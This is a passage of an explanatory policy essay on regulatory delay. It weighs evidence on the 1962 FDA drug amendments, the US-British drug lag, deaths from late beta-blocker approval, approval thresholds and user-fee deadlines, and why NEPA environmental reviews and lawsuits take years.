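He also used the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. On a harsh reading of these, 8 of 80 drugs from just before the amendments were ineffective, compared with 2 of 94 afterwards. He calculated that the law kept patients from spending about $139 million a year on poor drugs, or $56 million if those drugs would have lost sales over time anyway.

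Peltzman estimated that the losses were much larger. He measured them as consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would have paid for a drug and what they did pay. By his estimate, patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs, and about $50 million from weaker price competition. The net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year. He warned against taking the figures too literally, and he dealt with drug safety in a separate study.

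The weakest step is blaming the law for the entire shortfall. The number of new chemical entities had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. Peltzman's model attributes that drop to changes in demand, but his estimate then depends on the model's forecast of a recovery that never came. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* lists other possible causes. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries, better toxicology may have made testing more expensive, and thalidomide may have frightened companies and doctors. One economist quoted in the paper thought the number of new drugs would have declined even if the FDA had done nothing.

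Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison, since it did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. The number of new drugs declined there too, which suggests that American law wasn't the only cause. But Britain is an imperfect control because much of its decline was in drugs discovered in the United States. The American rules may therefore have reduced the supply of new drugs in both countries.

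Gieringer objects that sales are a poor measure of health, because worthless patent medicines once sold very well. He still concluded that regulation had somewhat harmed innovation, and he cites a study of 1970s data in which Steven Wiggins estimated a 60% reduction in new drugs. So the amendments probably deprived patients of some useful drugs, but Peltzman's dollar figures are too unreliable to show how much those drugs were worth.

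### The drug lag

At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that British patients could get and Americans could not. Peltzman, an economist, declined to argue about particular drugs. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, was better qualified to answer.

Wardell compared drug approvals in the United States and Britain, and critics called the gap he found the "drug lag". He updated the comparison in *Rx*, a 1979 article covering nine areas of medicine from 1962 to early 1979. The number of new drugs available only in Britain was three to four times the number available only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived first in Britain as in the United States. The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 51st to approve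 the tuberculosis drug rifampin.

Although some of the British drugs added little for patients, several treated serious diseases. From 1963 to 1973 the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, a leading cause of strokes.

At least some of the delay came from how the FDA applied the 1962 law, and managers could correct that without repealing it. FDA staff told Seidman that one reviewer with power over heart drugs distrusted whatever companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Managers began removing such bottlenecks in 1970, and in 1974 Wardell told Congress that the FDA had "improved markedly". The head of the FDA's drugs bureau, who appeared with him, retracted the agency's earlier denials of a drug lag.

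### Counting deaths from late beta blockers

Beta blockers are heart drugs that can prevent deaths among people who have had a heart attack. The FDA didn't approve one for that purpose until November 1981, and critics say thousands of people died each year because of the wait.

In 1979, Wardell estimated that practolol, a British beta blocker that American doctors could not yet prescribe, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if "used optimally." His article gives no calculation for this figure. Practolol was also an awkward example because it injured British patients, leading to about 1,000 claims. Wardell knew about its side effects but considered them small and controllable compared with the benefit to heart attack patients.

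The better-known figure came from the FDA itself. When it approved the beta blocker timolol, it estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer multiplied that estimate by the length of the delay:

- **Seven months**, from the publication of the main timolol trial to approval, gives roughly 4,000 to 5,800 deaths.
- **Seven years**, from the first clinical evidence for beta blockers in 1974, gives about 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

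Both results assume that patients would have started benefiting at the full rate on the day of approval, but doctors adopt drugs slowly. UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000) reported that many heart attack patients were still not getting beta-blockers 19 years after the timolol decision. If earlier approval had brought only a third of the expected benefit during the delay, the seven-month figure would fall to between 1,300 and 1,900 deaths, and the seven-year figure to between 15,000 and 23,000.

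Another beta blocker, propranolol, had been on sale in the United States since 1968, and doctors could legally prescribe it after heart attacks. Gieringer acknowledges this but says doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use. Companies also couldn't advertise that use.

Another problem with the seven-year version is that it assumes the FDA should have acted on the evidence available in 1974. Someone still had to run the large trial that settled the matter, and the FDA isn't responsible for all the time that took. But the agency did sometimes obstruct research. According to Wardell, in 1969 an FDA reviewer blocked a company's trial of aspirin for preventing second heart attacks, and the government began its own trial five years later.

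The seven-month delay may well have caused a thousand or more deaths. The 70,000 figure is closer to a worst case, and it depends on what level of proof the FDA should have accepted.

Lowering that level of proof can also harm patients. The FDA approved an arthritis drug called Oraflex through a new fast track, partly on foreign data, and the drug had to come off the market in 1982. Gieringer attributes 11 American deaths to it.

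### A reputation for safety

*A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market think tank FEE, applies the blame argument to the FDA and says that people who die waiting for a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". Congress added to the fear of blame in the 1960s and 1970s. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said the agency could find no congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

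The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives a fuller account, most notably in his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*. The FDA has far fewer resources than the industry it regulates, so much of its power depends on doctors, companies and politicians believing that it is competent and protects the public. Approving a dangerous drug damages that belief, and withdrawing the drug later doesn't fully repair it. Waiting lets the agency learn more before deciding, but it also damages the agency's reputation if sick people and their allies in Congress can show that the FDA is keeping a useful drug from them.

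This theory predicts that the FDA will approve a drug faster if its patients are organised, if newspapers cover their disease, or if they have no other treatment. In a 2002 study of 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000, Carpenter found that the agency approved drugs sooner for diseases with richer patient organisations and more press coverage. Those diseases might differ in other ways that affect approval times, but the history also supports the theory.

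In 1970, the FDA approved L-Dopa for Parkinson's disease before the usual final stage of trials, on condition that its makers monitor more than 1,000 patients. Wardell says it is widely acknowledged that congressmen with Parkinson's had urged the agency to do this. In 1987, the FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, after a review of less than four months. AIDS activists protested at its headquarters the next year, demanding faster access to other drugs.

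No comparable movement pushed for beta blockers. People with Parkinson's or AIDS knew they were ill and what they were waiting for, but most of the people a beta blocker would have saved after a heart attack had not yet had one. Patient pressure can therefore correct the bias towards delay for some diseases but leave it in place for others that kill more people.

### How much proof should a drug need?

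*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) looks for the amount of proof that does patients the least harm. By chance, a trial can pass an ineffective drug or fail an effective one. By convention, regulators limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, regardless of the disease.

In simplified form, the expected harm from a decision is

(1 − *p*) × *a* × *S* + *p* × *b* × *D*.

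Here *p* is the chance that the drug works, *a* is the chance of approving it if it doesn't, and *b* is the chance of rejecting it if it does. *S* is the harm from a useless drug's side effects, and *D* is the harm from leaving the disease untreated. Isakov and colleagues used a national study of the burden of disease to weigh the two kinds of harm.

For a trial of a given size, lowering *a* raises *b*. A typical trial might have a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug and a 20% chance of failing a good one. If the regulator accepted a 20% chance of passing a useless drug, the chance of failing a good one would fall to 2.5%. The table compares these two standards, using made-up figures for the harms and assuming a 50% chance that the drug works.

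| Invented case | Harm from approving a useless drug (*S*) | Harm from rejecting a good drug (*D*) | Expected harm, strict standard | Expected harm, loose standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly disease | 10 | 100 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| Mild disease | 100 | 10 | 2.3 | 10.1 |

The loose standard does much less harm when the disease is deadly, because patients have little to lose from a drug that fails. When the disease is mild, side effects matter more and the strict standard is better.

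In the 2015 version of the paper, the best threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. By this measure, the FDA's usual standard was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

A looser threshold would be less attractive if few of the drugs in trials worked. If only one in ten did, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless under the strict standard in the example, compared with about 65% under the loose one. Patients and insurers would be paying for mostly worthless treatments, and doctors couldn't easily tell which ones. Companies might also test more drugs that were unlikely to work if approval got easier, which would make the problem worse.

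The FDA has always had some flexibility in applying its standard. Wardell describes a drug for a form of encephalitis (brain inflammation) that cut the death rate from 70% to under 30% in a single trial of about 50 patients. The agency found a way around its two-trial rule rather than give more dying patients a placebo. But the conventional threshold is still the usual starting point. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine new results with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a statistician's commentary, expressed disappointment that the draft's first design approach was to calibrate such trials to the rate of false approvals.

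### Accelerated approval and its failures

Since 1992 the FDA has had a formal way to approve drugs for serious diseases on less proof. Under accelerated approval, it can approve a drug because the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. The pathway grew largely out of the AIDS crisis, and it helped get effective HIV drugs to patients years earlier than full trials would have allowed.

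Accelerated approval has a mixed record in cancer. In a 2024 *JAMA* paper, Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Only 20 had been shown in a confirmatory trial to help patients live longer or better, although the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval.

We should expect some failures under Isakov and colleagues' analysis, since the best policy for a deadly disease approves more drugs that don't work. Leaving those drugs on sale for years is harder to defend. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. By then, Congress had given the agency the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

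Pressure from patients can also lead the FDA to approve a drug on too little evidence. In 2021, after a campaign by patient groups, the agency approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its 11 outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed the drug worked. Biogen, the manufacturer, discontinued Aduhelm in 2024. Carpenter's theory can explain this approval as well as the delays of the 1960s, because in this case the agency faced a large, organised group of patients with few alternatives.

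### Did the caution last?

The FDA now reviews drugs much faster than it did in the 1970s:

| Period | Typical FDA review time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 34 months on average | GAO, as reported by Wardell |
| Early 1980s, important new drugs | 19 months on average | Gieringer |
| 2001–2010 | 322 days (median) | Downing and colleagues |
| 2011–2015 | 306 days (median) | Downing and colleagues |

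The figures aren't strictly comparable, but the change is too large to be explained by differences in measurement. One likely cause is the fees that drug companies began paying in 1992, which came with target dates for decisions.

The drug lag with Europe also reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues published these comparisons in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012 and 2017. In the later period, the European Medicines Agency took a median of 383 days to review a drug, 77 days longer than the FDA. About 64% of the drugs that both the United States and Europe approved between 2001 and 2010 reached the United States first. Some of that lead reflects companies' decisions to apply first in the most profitable market. Review times also exclude the years of trials before a company applies, where much of the burden of the 1962 amendments fell.

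In 2025 the Trump administration pushed for even faster reviews while cutting staff. The health department set out to eliminate about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said drug reviewers would be spared, but in June the FDA told one company, KalVista, that it would miss a decision date because of its workload. The agency approved the drug within a few weeks. Also in June, the FDA announced vouchers for products that served national priorities. It aimed to review these products in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. The first approval under the program, that December, was for an antibiotic that doctors had used for years, so it was a weak test of whether such fast reviews are safe for new drugs.

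The FDA also loosened its standard of proof. In February 2026 its leaders said that one good trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough, which reversed the usual reading of the 1962 law. But the agency could still be strict when its leaders wanted it to be. That month Moderna disclosed that the FDA had refused to review its new flu vaccine because the agency objected to the older vaccine used for comparison in the trial. The FDA changed its mind about a week later.

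## Why environmental reviews take years

Unlike the drug laws, NEPA gives nobody the power to veto a project, even if a study's findings are alarming. Yet full reviews have typically taken two to four years, and two took more than twenty.

### From notice to decision

An agency first decides how much study a project needs. Most routine actions need very little because they fall under a categorical exclusion, a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect. If the agency isn't sure, it writes an environmental assessment, a shorter document that may lead to a full study. The full study is called an environmental impact statement. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, describe the usual steps:

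1. The agency publishes a notice of intent and invites comments on the plan and its alternatives.
2. It publishes a draft statement that compares the alternatives, and the public gets at least 45 days to comment.
3. It publishes a final statement that responds to the comments.
4. At least 30 days later, it announces its choice in a record of decision.

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, set out these steps in regulations. CEQ finalized its withdrawal of those regulations in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but nearly all the evidence on delay comes from the older system.

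NEPA contained no provision for review by the courts when Congress passed it. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, a federal appeals court ruled that judges should check closely whether agencies had followed the procedure, but should not replace an agency's judgement with their own. A judge who finds a gap in the study can halt the project until the agency fills it, and the agency may then approve the same project again. Opponents therefore can't use NEPA to ban a project permanently, but they can delay it, sometimes long enough to end it.

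### How long reviews take

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) covers 1,276 full statements. From the notice of intent to the record of decision, they took a median of 3.5 years and a mean of 4.5. The mean is higher because some reviews took far longer than the rest. A quarter took less than 2.2 years, and another quarter more than 6.

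*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives the Council on Environmental Quality's latest figures. Its headline numbers measure time only to the final statement, an earlier endpoint than the old figures used, so they would be shorter even if reviews had not sped up. An endnote also gives figures on the old basis.

| Years covered | Clock stops at | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
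| 2010–2018 | Record of decision | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 2021–2024 | Record of decision | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 2010–2018 | Final statement | 3.2 years | Not given |
| 2019–2024 | Final statement | 2.8 years | Not given |
| 2024 only | Final statement | 2.2 years | Not given |

Reviews got faster on both measures. But both measures start at the notice of intent, and some agencies publish that notice only after months of gathering data and consulting other offices. An agency could improve its record just by publishing the notice later. The figures also leave out unfinished reviews and don't subtract pauses, such as when a project loses its funding.

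Environmental impact statements are very long. The Council on Environmental Quality's old rules recommended fewer than 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. The *CEQ Report on Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) found a median of 447 pages and a mean of 661, plus appendices that averaged another 1,042. Only 7% kept to 150 pages. By contrast, most of the 423 statements that state highway departments drafted in the summer of 1971 had fewer than 15 pages.

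Review times vary a lot between agencies. The Federal Highway Administration averaged 7.4 years in the 2020 report, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which reviews projects such as gas pipelines, averaged 2.7 years. Both agencies followed the same law, so its basic requirements can't be the whole explanation.

### Fear of lawsuits

Most lawsuits begin after the review is over, so CEQ's figures mostly exclude time spent in court. If lawsuits make the review itself longer, it is mainly because agencies expect to be sued.

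A possible reason, according to Bennon and Wilson, is that judges usually defer to an agency's conclusions about an effect it has studied but are much less forgiving if it left out an effect or an alternative. Opponents therefore look for omissions, and agencies try to study everything, which people in the field call "litigation-proofing". Bennon and Wilson cite a survey in which Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental effects as a reason for writing a full statement.

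They also examined 355 large transport and energy projects that completed a full statement between 2010 and 2018. They found lawsuits over 100 of them, or 28%, and 89 of those involved a NEPA claim. The rate varied widely by type of project:

| Type of project | Number | Share with a lawsuit | Average length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 years |
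| Wind power | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 years |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 years |

Bennon and Wilson suggest that private energy developers, with their own money at stake, would rather finish the study quickly and accept the risk of a lawsuit, while public highway agencies can tolerate the delay of further revisions. This is plausible, but highways and solar farms differ in many other ways, and solar was the only sector with a statistically significant link to lawsuits after Bennon and Wilson controlled for other factors. The survey is probably better evidence of litigation-proofing than the comparison between sectors.

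Time in court adds to the time spent on the review. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours changing the law, examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation*. Agencies won about 80% of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental study and the end of the appeal. The institute concludes that NEPA litigation mostly works as a form of delay.

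Eric Biber, a law professor, argues in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* that a study of appeals overstates the typical delay, because many cases end in a lower court or a settlement, usually sooner. The Breakthrough Institute's follow-up study, *The Procedural Hangover*, partly fixed this by adding lower-court cases, for a total of more than 1,400. It found that the median project spent one year and seven months in court, and that 26% of rulings identified a legal flaw the agency had to correct.

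Those win rates are weak evidence of whether the lawsuits had merit, because both sides choose which cases to fight and which to settle, as Biber points out in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025). Agencies also have reason to fear lawsuits even if they usually win. A one-in-four chance of having to redo a study is a good reason to write a longer one, and the longer studies may be why agencies win the other three-quarters of cases.

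The Breakthrough Institute's leading example is the Smokey Project, a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of California forest to reduce wildfire risk. The Forest Service finished the paperwork in 2012, and an environmental group sued the next year over the threatened northern spotted owl. In 2017, a judge agreed that the study was inadequate and halted the work. The agency supplied more information, the judge lifted the order in March 2018, and an appeals court sided with the agency in 2019. In 2020, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site.

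In this example, the judge found a real legal flaw. The court order had ended more than two years before the fire, so the order can't explain the whole delay. The institute acknowledges that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the damage.

### Thin staffing and other hurdles

Forrest Fleischman, a forestry professor at the University of Minnesota, doubts that NEPA is the main obstacle, at least in national forests. In *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues (2020) examined 33,976 Forest Service decisions from 2005 to 2018. Only 1.9% went through a full impact statement, and the agency was completing fewer reviews over time. The paper suggests that the agency may no longer have the resources for routine land management, according to The Smokey Wire's *USFS NEPA Study* (2020). "I think the main story is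 budgeting," Fleischman told Heller (2020) in *Study counters claim that NEPA hobbles projects*.

In *Response to the journal of forestry article*, Morgan, Niccolucci and Berg (2021) agreed that the number of reviews had fallen but found that the budgets supporting them were flat or rising. Experienced staff can leave even while budgets rise, so the Forest Service may still have been short of people, but the case for this is weaker than the original paper implied.

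David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, studied federal permitting for renewable energy nationwide in *Permitting Reform's False Choice* (2024). He reported in Utility Dive that less than 5% of the wind and solar projects built from 2010 to 2021 needed a comprehensive environmental review or a bespoke permit. If that is right, NEPA can't have directly delayed most of the others for long.

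Adelman's figure covers only completed projects. It leaves out developers who gave up during a federal review, while those who chose private land to avoid NEPA count as evidence that the law is not a burden. There are probably developers of both kinds, but the study can't show how many.

Renewable projects also face other long waits. The Environmental Law Institute's *An "Abundance" of Questions* cites a finding that developers eventually built only 19% of the projects they asked to connect to the electricity grid between 2000 and 2018. They withdrew more than 70% of the requests. Faster environmental impact statements wouldn't have shortened the wait for a grid connection.

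Many projects are still unfinished years after their reviews end. By autumn 2022, at least four years after the final statement, only 47% of the projects Bennon and Wilson studied were complete. Another 24% were under construction, 16% were still in planning, and 14% had been cancelled. Projects that faced lawsuits were more likely to be cancelled, though a project's unpopularity might explain both the lawsuit and the cancellation.

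### Citizens who ask for more

Spending per mile on US interstate highways more than tripled between 1956 and 1993 after adjusting for inflation, according to Bennon and Wilson's summary of a study by the economists Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow. The prices of labour and materials hardly changed over that period. Rising incomes and house prices statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase, but not mainly because land cost more. The link between income and cost appeared only after 1970. Highways also became more winding and used more structures such as bridges.

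Brooks and Liscow's explanation is "citizen voice". Richer residents could always complain, but after 1970 they had new laws, courts and organised groups to help them get a route moved or a barrier built. NEPA was one of those laws, but Congress passed several others in the same few years, and Brooks and Liscow can't separate their effects. Richer communities may also have wanted better highways and been willing to pay for them.

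The Century Freeway in Los Angeles shows how much citizens could win by suing. Local and environmental groups sued under NEPA and a similar California law, and a judge stopped the project in 1972, after the state had cleared a third of the route. A 1979 settlement required the state to build new housing at an expected cost of $300 million. The freeway, originally budgeted at $500 million, opened in 1993 and cost about $2.2 billion.

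Sometimes the threat of a lawsuit is enough to win concessions. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", which put a city highway underground, signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or make up for the project's effects. These agreements accounted for half of the project's total cost.

The studies are cheap compared with these sums. The Energy Department reported that its full environmental impact statements cost an average of $5.8 million between 2003 and 2012. If NEPA has made infrastructure much more expensive, it has done so mostly through redesign, concessions and delay.

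In *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (2025), Liscow says NEPA contributes significantly to slow and expensive building, and recommends less litigation at the end of the process in return for broader public participation at the start. That would help if people sue because nobody listened to them earlier, but it would do less about opponents who don't want the project at all.

### Why the headlines contradict each other

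Defenders of NEPA say that lawsuits are extremely rare, and critics say that they are routine for important projects. Both can be right, because the rate depends on which decisions are counted. Bennon and Wilson cite an earlier estimate that opponents challenge about one in 450 of all NEPA decisions, including the smallest. When they counted only large projects that needed a full statement, they found lawsuits over more than one in four.

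Suppose that agencies make 10,000 decisions in a year:

| Invented case | Decisions | Lawsuits | Share with a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusions | 9,500 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Environmental assessments | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Full statements, smaller projects | 75 | 3 | 4% |
| Full statements, large infrastructure | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| **All decisions** | **10,000** | **25** | **0.25%** |

Suppose 99.75% of environmental review decisions never reach a court, but large infrastructure projects have a 28% chance of a lawsuit. A defender of the process can truthfully cite the first figure, and a critic can cite the second. Court records would also overrepresent full environmental impact statements, which in this example make up 1% of decisions but 40% of lawsuits. The real pattern is similar, since the Breakthrough Institute found that full statements were about 1% of reviews but 37% of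 lower-court rulings.

The critic's figure is more useful for planning a power line, and the defender's for judging how much of the government's work ends up in court. Neither covers projects that nobody proposed because the process looked too risky. Biber suggests choosing an important type of project, such as power lines, and following every proposal from the start to see what kind of review it gets, whether anyone sues and whether it goes ahead. Bennon and Wilson came fairly close to this, but their sample includes only completed statements, so it leaves out projects that never got through the review.

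### What the reviews achieve

The evidence on the benefits of environmental review is much weaker than the evidence on delay. CEQ's reports cover how many years reviews take and how many pages they fill, but not how much harm they prevent. Bennon and Wilson infer that NEPA is probably good for the environment, because an agency that has to study the damage and consider alternatives will sometimes choose a less harmful one. They say it would be impossible to prove that NEPA caused the improvements in air and water since 1970, and the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act are obvious alternative explanations.

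There is better evidence that the process changes designs. Planners put highways in tunnels, moved new airports to the edges of cities and made expensive promises to the neighbours. These changes show that the law had an effect, but not that the effect was worthwhile. Some protected people from noise and pollution. Others, according to research that Bennon and Wilson cite, were concessions to groups that used their leverage for purposes unrelated to the project's damage.

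The Breakthrough Institute argues that most NEPA lawsuits change nothing important about the projects they target. Biber replies that lawsuits may also affect projects that never reach court. An agency that expects a lawsuit may move a road away from a wetland before anyone complains. It may also spend a year documenting effects that nobody cares about. A study of lawsuits can't show how often either happens.

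The process can also delay projects that would help the environment. Opponents sued over a larger share of solar and light rail projects than of highway improvements. Most lawsuits are over local harms, and the judge considers only whether the agency studied the harm in the complaint, not whether the project would do more good than damage overall.

### Who is responsible for the delay?

Most of the time in an environmental review passes while the agency is writing. In CEQ's 2020 figures, the average review took two years and eight months to go from the notice of intent to the draft statement, and another year and five months to reach the final statement. But an agency can't write about a project while the applicant keeps redesigning it, and some of the work may be done only so that the review will hold up in court.

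Since 2023, agencies have had to explain to Congress why they missed the law's new time limits. The Council on Environmental Quality (2025) collected explanations for 153 late environmental assessments but only 2 late full statements, so the list mostly covers smaller reviews. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for building in wetlands and waterways, accounted for 85 of the assessments.

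In many of its entries in the Council on Environmental Quality list, the Corps blames the applicant for changing the plans or answering slowly. In others, it cites consultations under the Endangered Species Act or a missing state water-quality certificate. For about a dozen projects, it used the same vague sentence, saying its internal delay "potentially included such factors as large workload". One assessment was delayed at an air force base in California that had lost half of its natural resources staff. Another, for a building at Fort Meade in Maryland, was stuck for months in the base's legal office, waiting for a signature. Very few entries mention a lawsuit.

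The list is good evidence that ordinary reviews often run late for reasons that have little to do with courts. But agencies have an obvious reason to blame applicants, and an official who writes 200 extra pages to be safe is unlikely to report fear of litigation as the cause. Courts probably matter much more for large, controversial projects, where a lawsuit is a realistic threat. Nobody has reliably measured how much of the delay comes from courts and how much from other causes, or how much of the agencies' own slowness comes from their budgets.

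The reason for the delay affects which remedy would work. More staff could have gotten the signature at Fort Meade within a week. But at an agency that mainly fears losing in court, new staff might just write a longer environmental impact statement.

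## Do deadlines speed review without making it worse?

By the early 1990s drug companies were frustrated by how long the FDA took to review drugs, and the agency said it needed more reviewers to go faster. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that help fund the reviews, and the agency aims to decide by set dates. More than thirty years of data make this the best test of whether a deadline can speed up a review system without damaging it.

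### The bargain of 1992

The FDA agreed to act on 90% of applications on time, which meant within six months for priority drugs (those that offer a significant improvement over existing treatments) and within 12 months for the rest. After Congress renewed the law in 1997, the 12-month deadline was shortened to 10 months.

To "act" means to give the company an answer, which can be a refusal. A drug doesn't automatically go on sale when its date passes, and no law forces the FDA to meet the dates. But the FDA has a reason to meet them, because the Act lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and the fees pay for a large part of the staff. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that once a drug is late, it can no longer count towards the year's target, so reviewers have less reason to hurry it than to hurry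 a drug that is still on time.

The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The 2001 average was still well over the target because the deadline applies to each round of review, and many drugs need several. The antibiotic Ketek took 49 months over three rounds, and the FDA could have met its target in each.

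### More staff or a stricter clock?

The new funding and the deadlines were introduced at the same time, so it is hard to tell which made reviews faster. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. In a 2003 article in *Health Affairs*, Carpenter and colleagues concluded that more staff led to shorter reviews, and that the amount of funding mattered more than whether companies or taxpayers provided it. The mix of drugs also changed. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the average number of approvals with priority review more than doubled after 1992, so more drugs were on the six-month schedule.

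Deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. Carpenter's 2012 study covers 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and controls for staff size. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still waiting for a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chances had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak first came in the twelfth month, then moved to the tenth when the deadline moved, a shift that extra staff can't explain.

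The staff probably account for much of the gain in speed, though the deadline may have helped by making managers assign them to the oldest files. A deadline does little without enough people to meet it, as the drug company KalVista found in 2025 when the FDA missed the decision date for its drug.

### Life-years gained and lost

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) tried to weigh the benefits of faster approval under the 1992 law against the harm. It used drug sales to estimate how much patients and companies gained from earlier access, and converted that gain into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years. The paper calls this an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the law was responsible for every drug later withdrawn for safety reasons and that those drugs helped nobody.

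Even so, the upper bound may be too low. It relies on reports that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA when they suspect a drug has hurt someone, and most side effects go unreported.

The painkiller Vioxx shows how much this could matter. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of the people in the lower estimate died, as Graham's team assumed, and each lost 16 years of life, the total loss was about 620,000 years, twice the largest estimate of what faster review gained. An FDA official objected that the estimate of deaths came from a model based on a series of assumptions.

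It isn't clear that the deadline was to blame for Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999, three days before the six-month deadline, but the clearest warning came from a large trial whose results were reported the following year, and Merck kept selling the drug until 2004. Reviewers might have found nothing even with more time. Philipson and his co-authors may well be right about the benefits of faster review for most drugs, but a single mistake with a very popular drug can outweigh them.

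### Did the rush let bad drugs through?

In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. About 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or had to carry a new boxed warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label, compared with 3% of the others. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline.

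The FDA replied by publishing its own list of 314 drugs and found much smaller differences that could easily be due to chance. Carpenter then corrected his figures. He admitted leaving out "four or five of the black box warnings" but said the FDA had also missed many, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

| Later problem | 88 approvals just before a deadline | 226 other approvals |
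|---|---|---|
| Safety withdrawal (FDA data) | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| New boxed warning (FDA data) | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |
| Either one, combining the FDA's two lists | 13 (15%) | 23 (10%) |
| Either one, Carpenter's corrected figures | 15% | 5% |

The two sides agreed about the deadline drugs and disagreed mainly about the others. The numbers are also small, with five deadline approvals among the 11 withdrawn drugs when about three would be expected if the deadline had no effect.

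Two problems with the FDA's comparison group could hide a real effect of the deadline, though. Of the group's 19 drugs with new boxed warnings, 16 had needed two or three rounds of review, so the FDA was partly comparing hurried approvals with drugs it had already sent back at least once. Seven of those 16 were antidepressants and antipsychotics that got their warnings when the FDA put the same warning on a whole class of drugs, so those warnings are weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed a particular application.

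Carpenter's comparison has a different weakness, which is that reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until the last week. The deadline drugs would then turn out worse even if nobody rushed. To reduce this bias, the 2012 paper adjusted for each drug's disease, novelty and priority status, and matched similar drugs in a further test. Among 337 drugs, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high for deadline approvals, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The second figure is very imprecise, since its standard error is consistent with anything from about 1.5 to 32.

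The paper also suggests how a deadline might do harm. In the last weeks of a review, the FDA settles the wording of the label and hears from outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time for both. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs were less likely to go before an advisory committee after the deadlines took effect, though they call this evidence preliminary.

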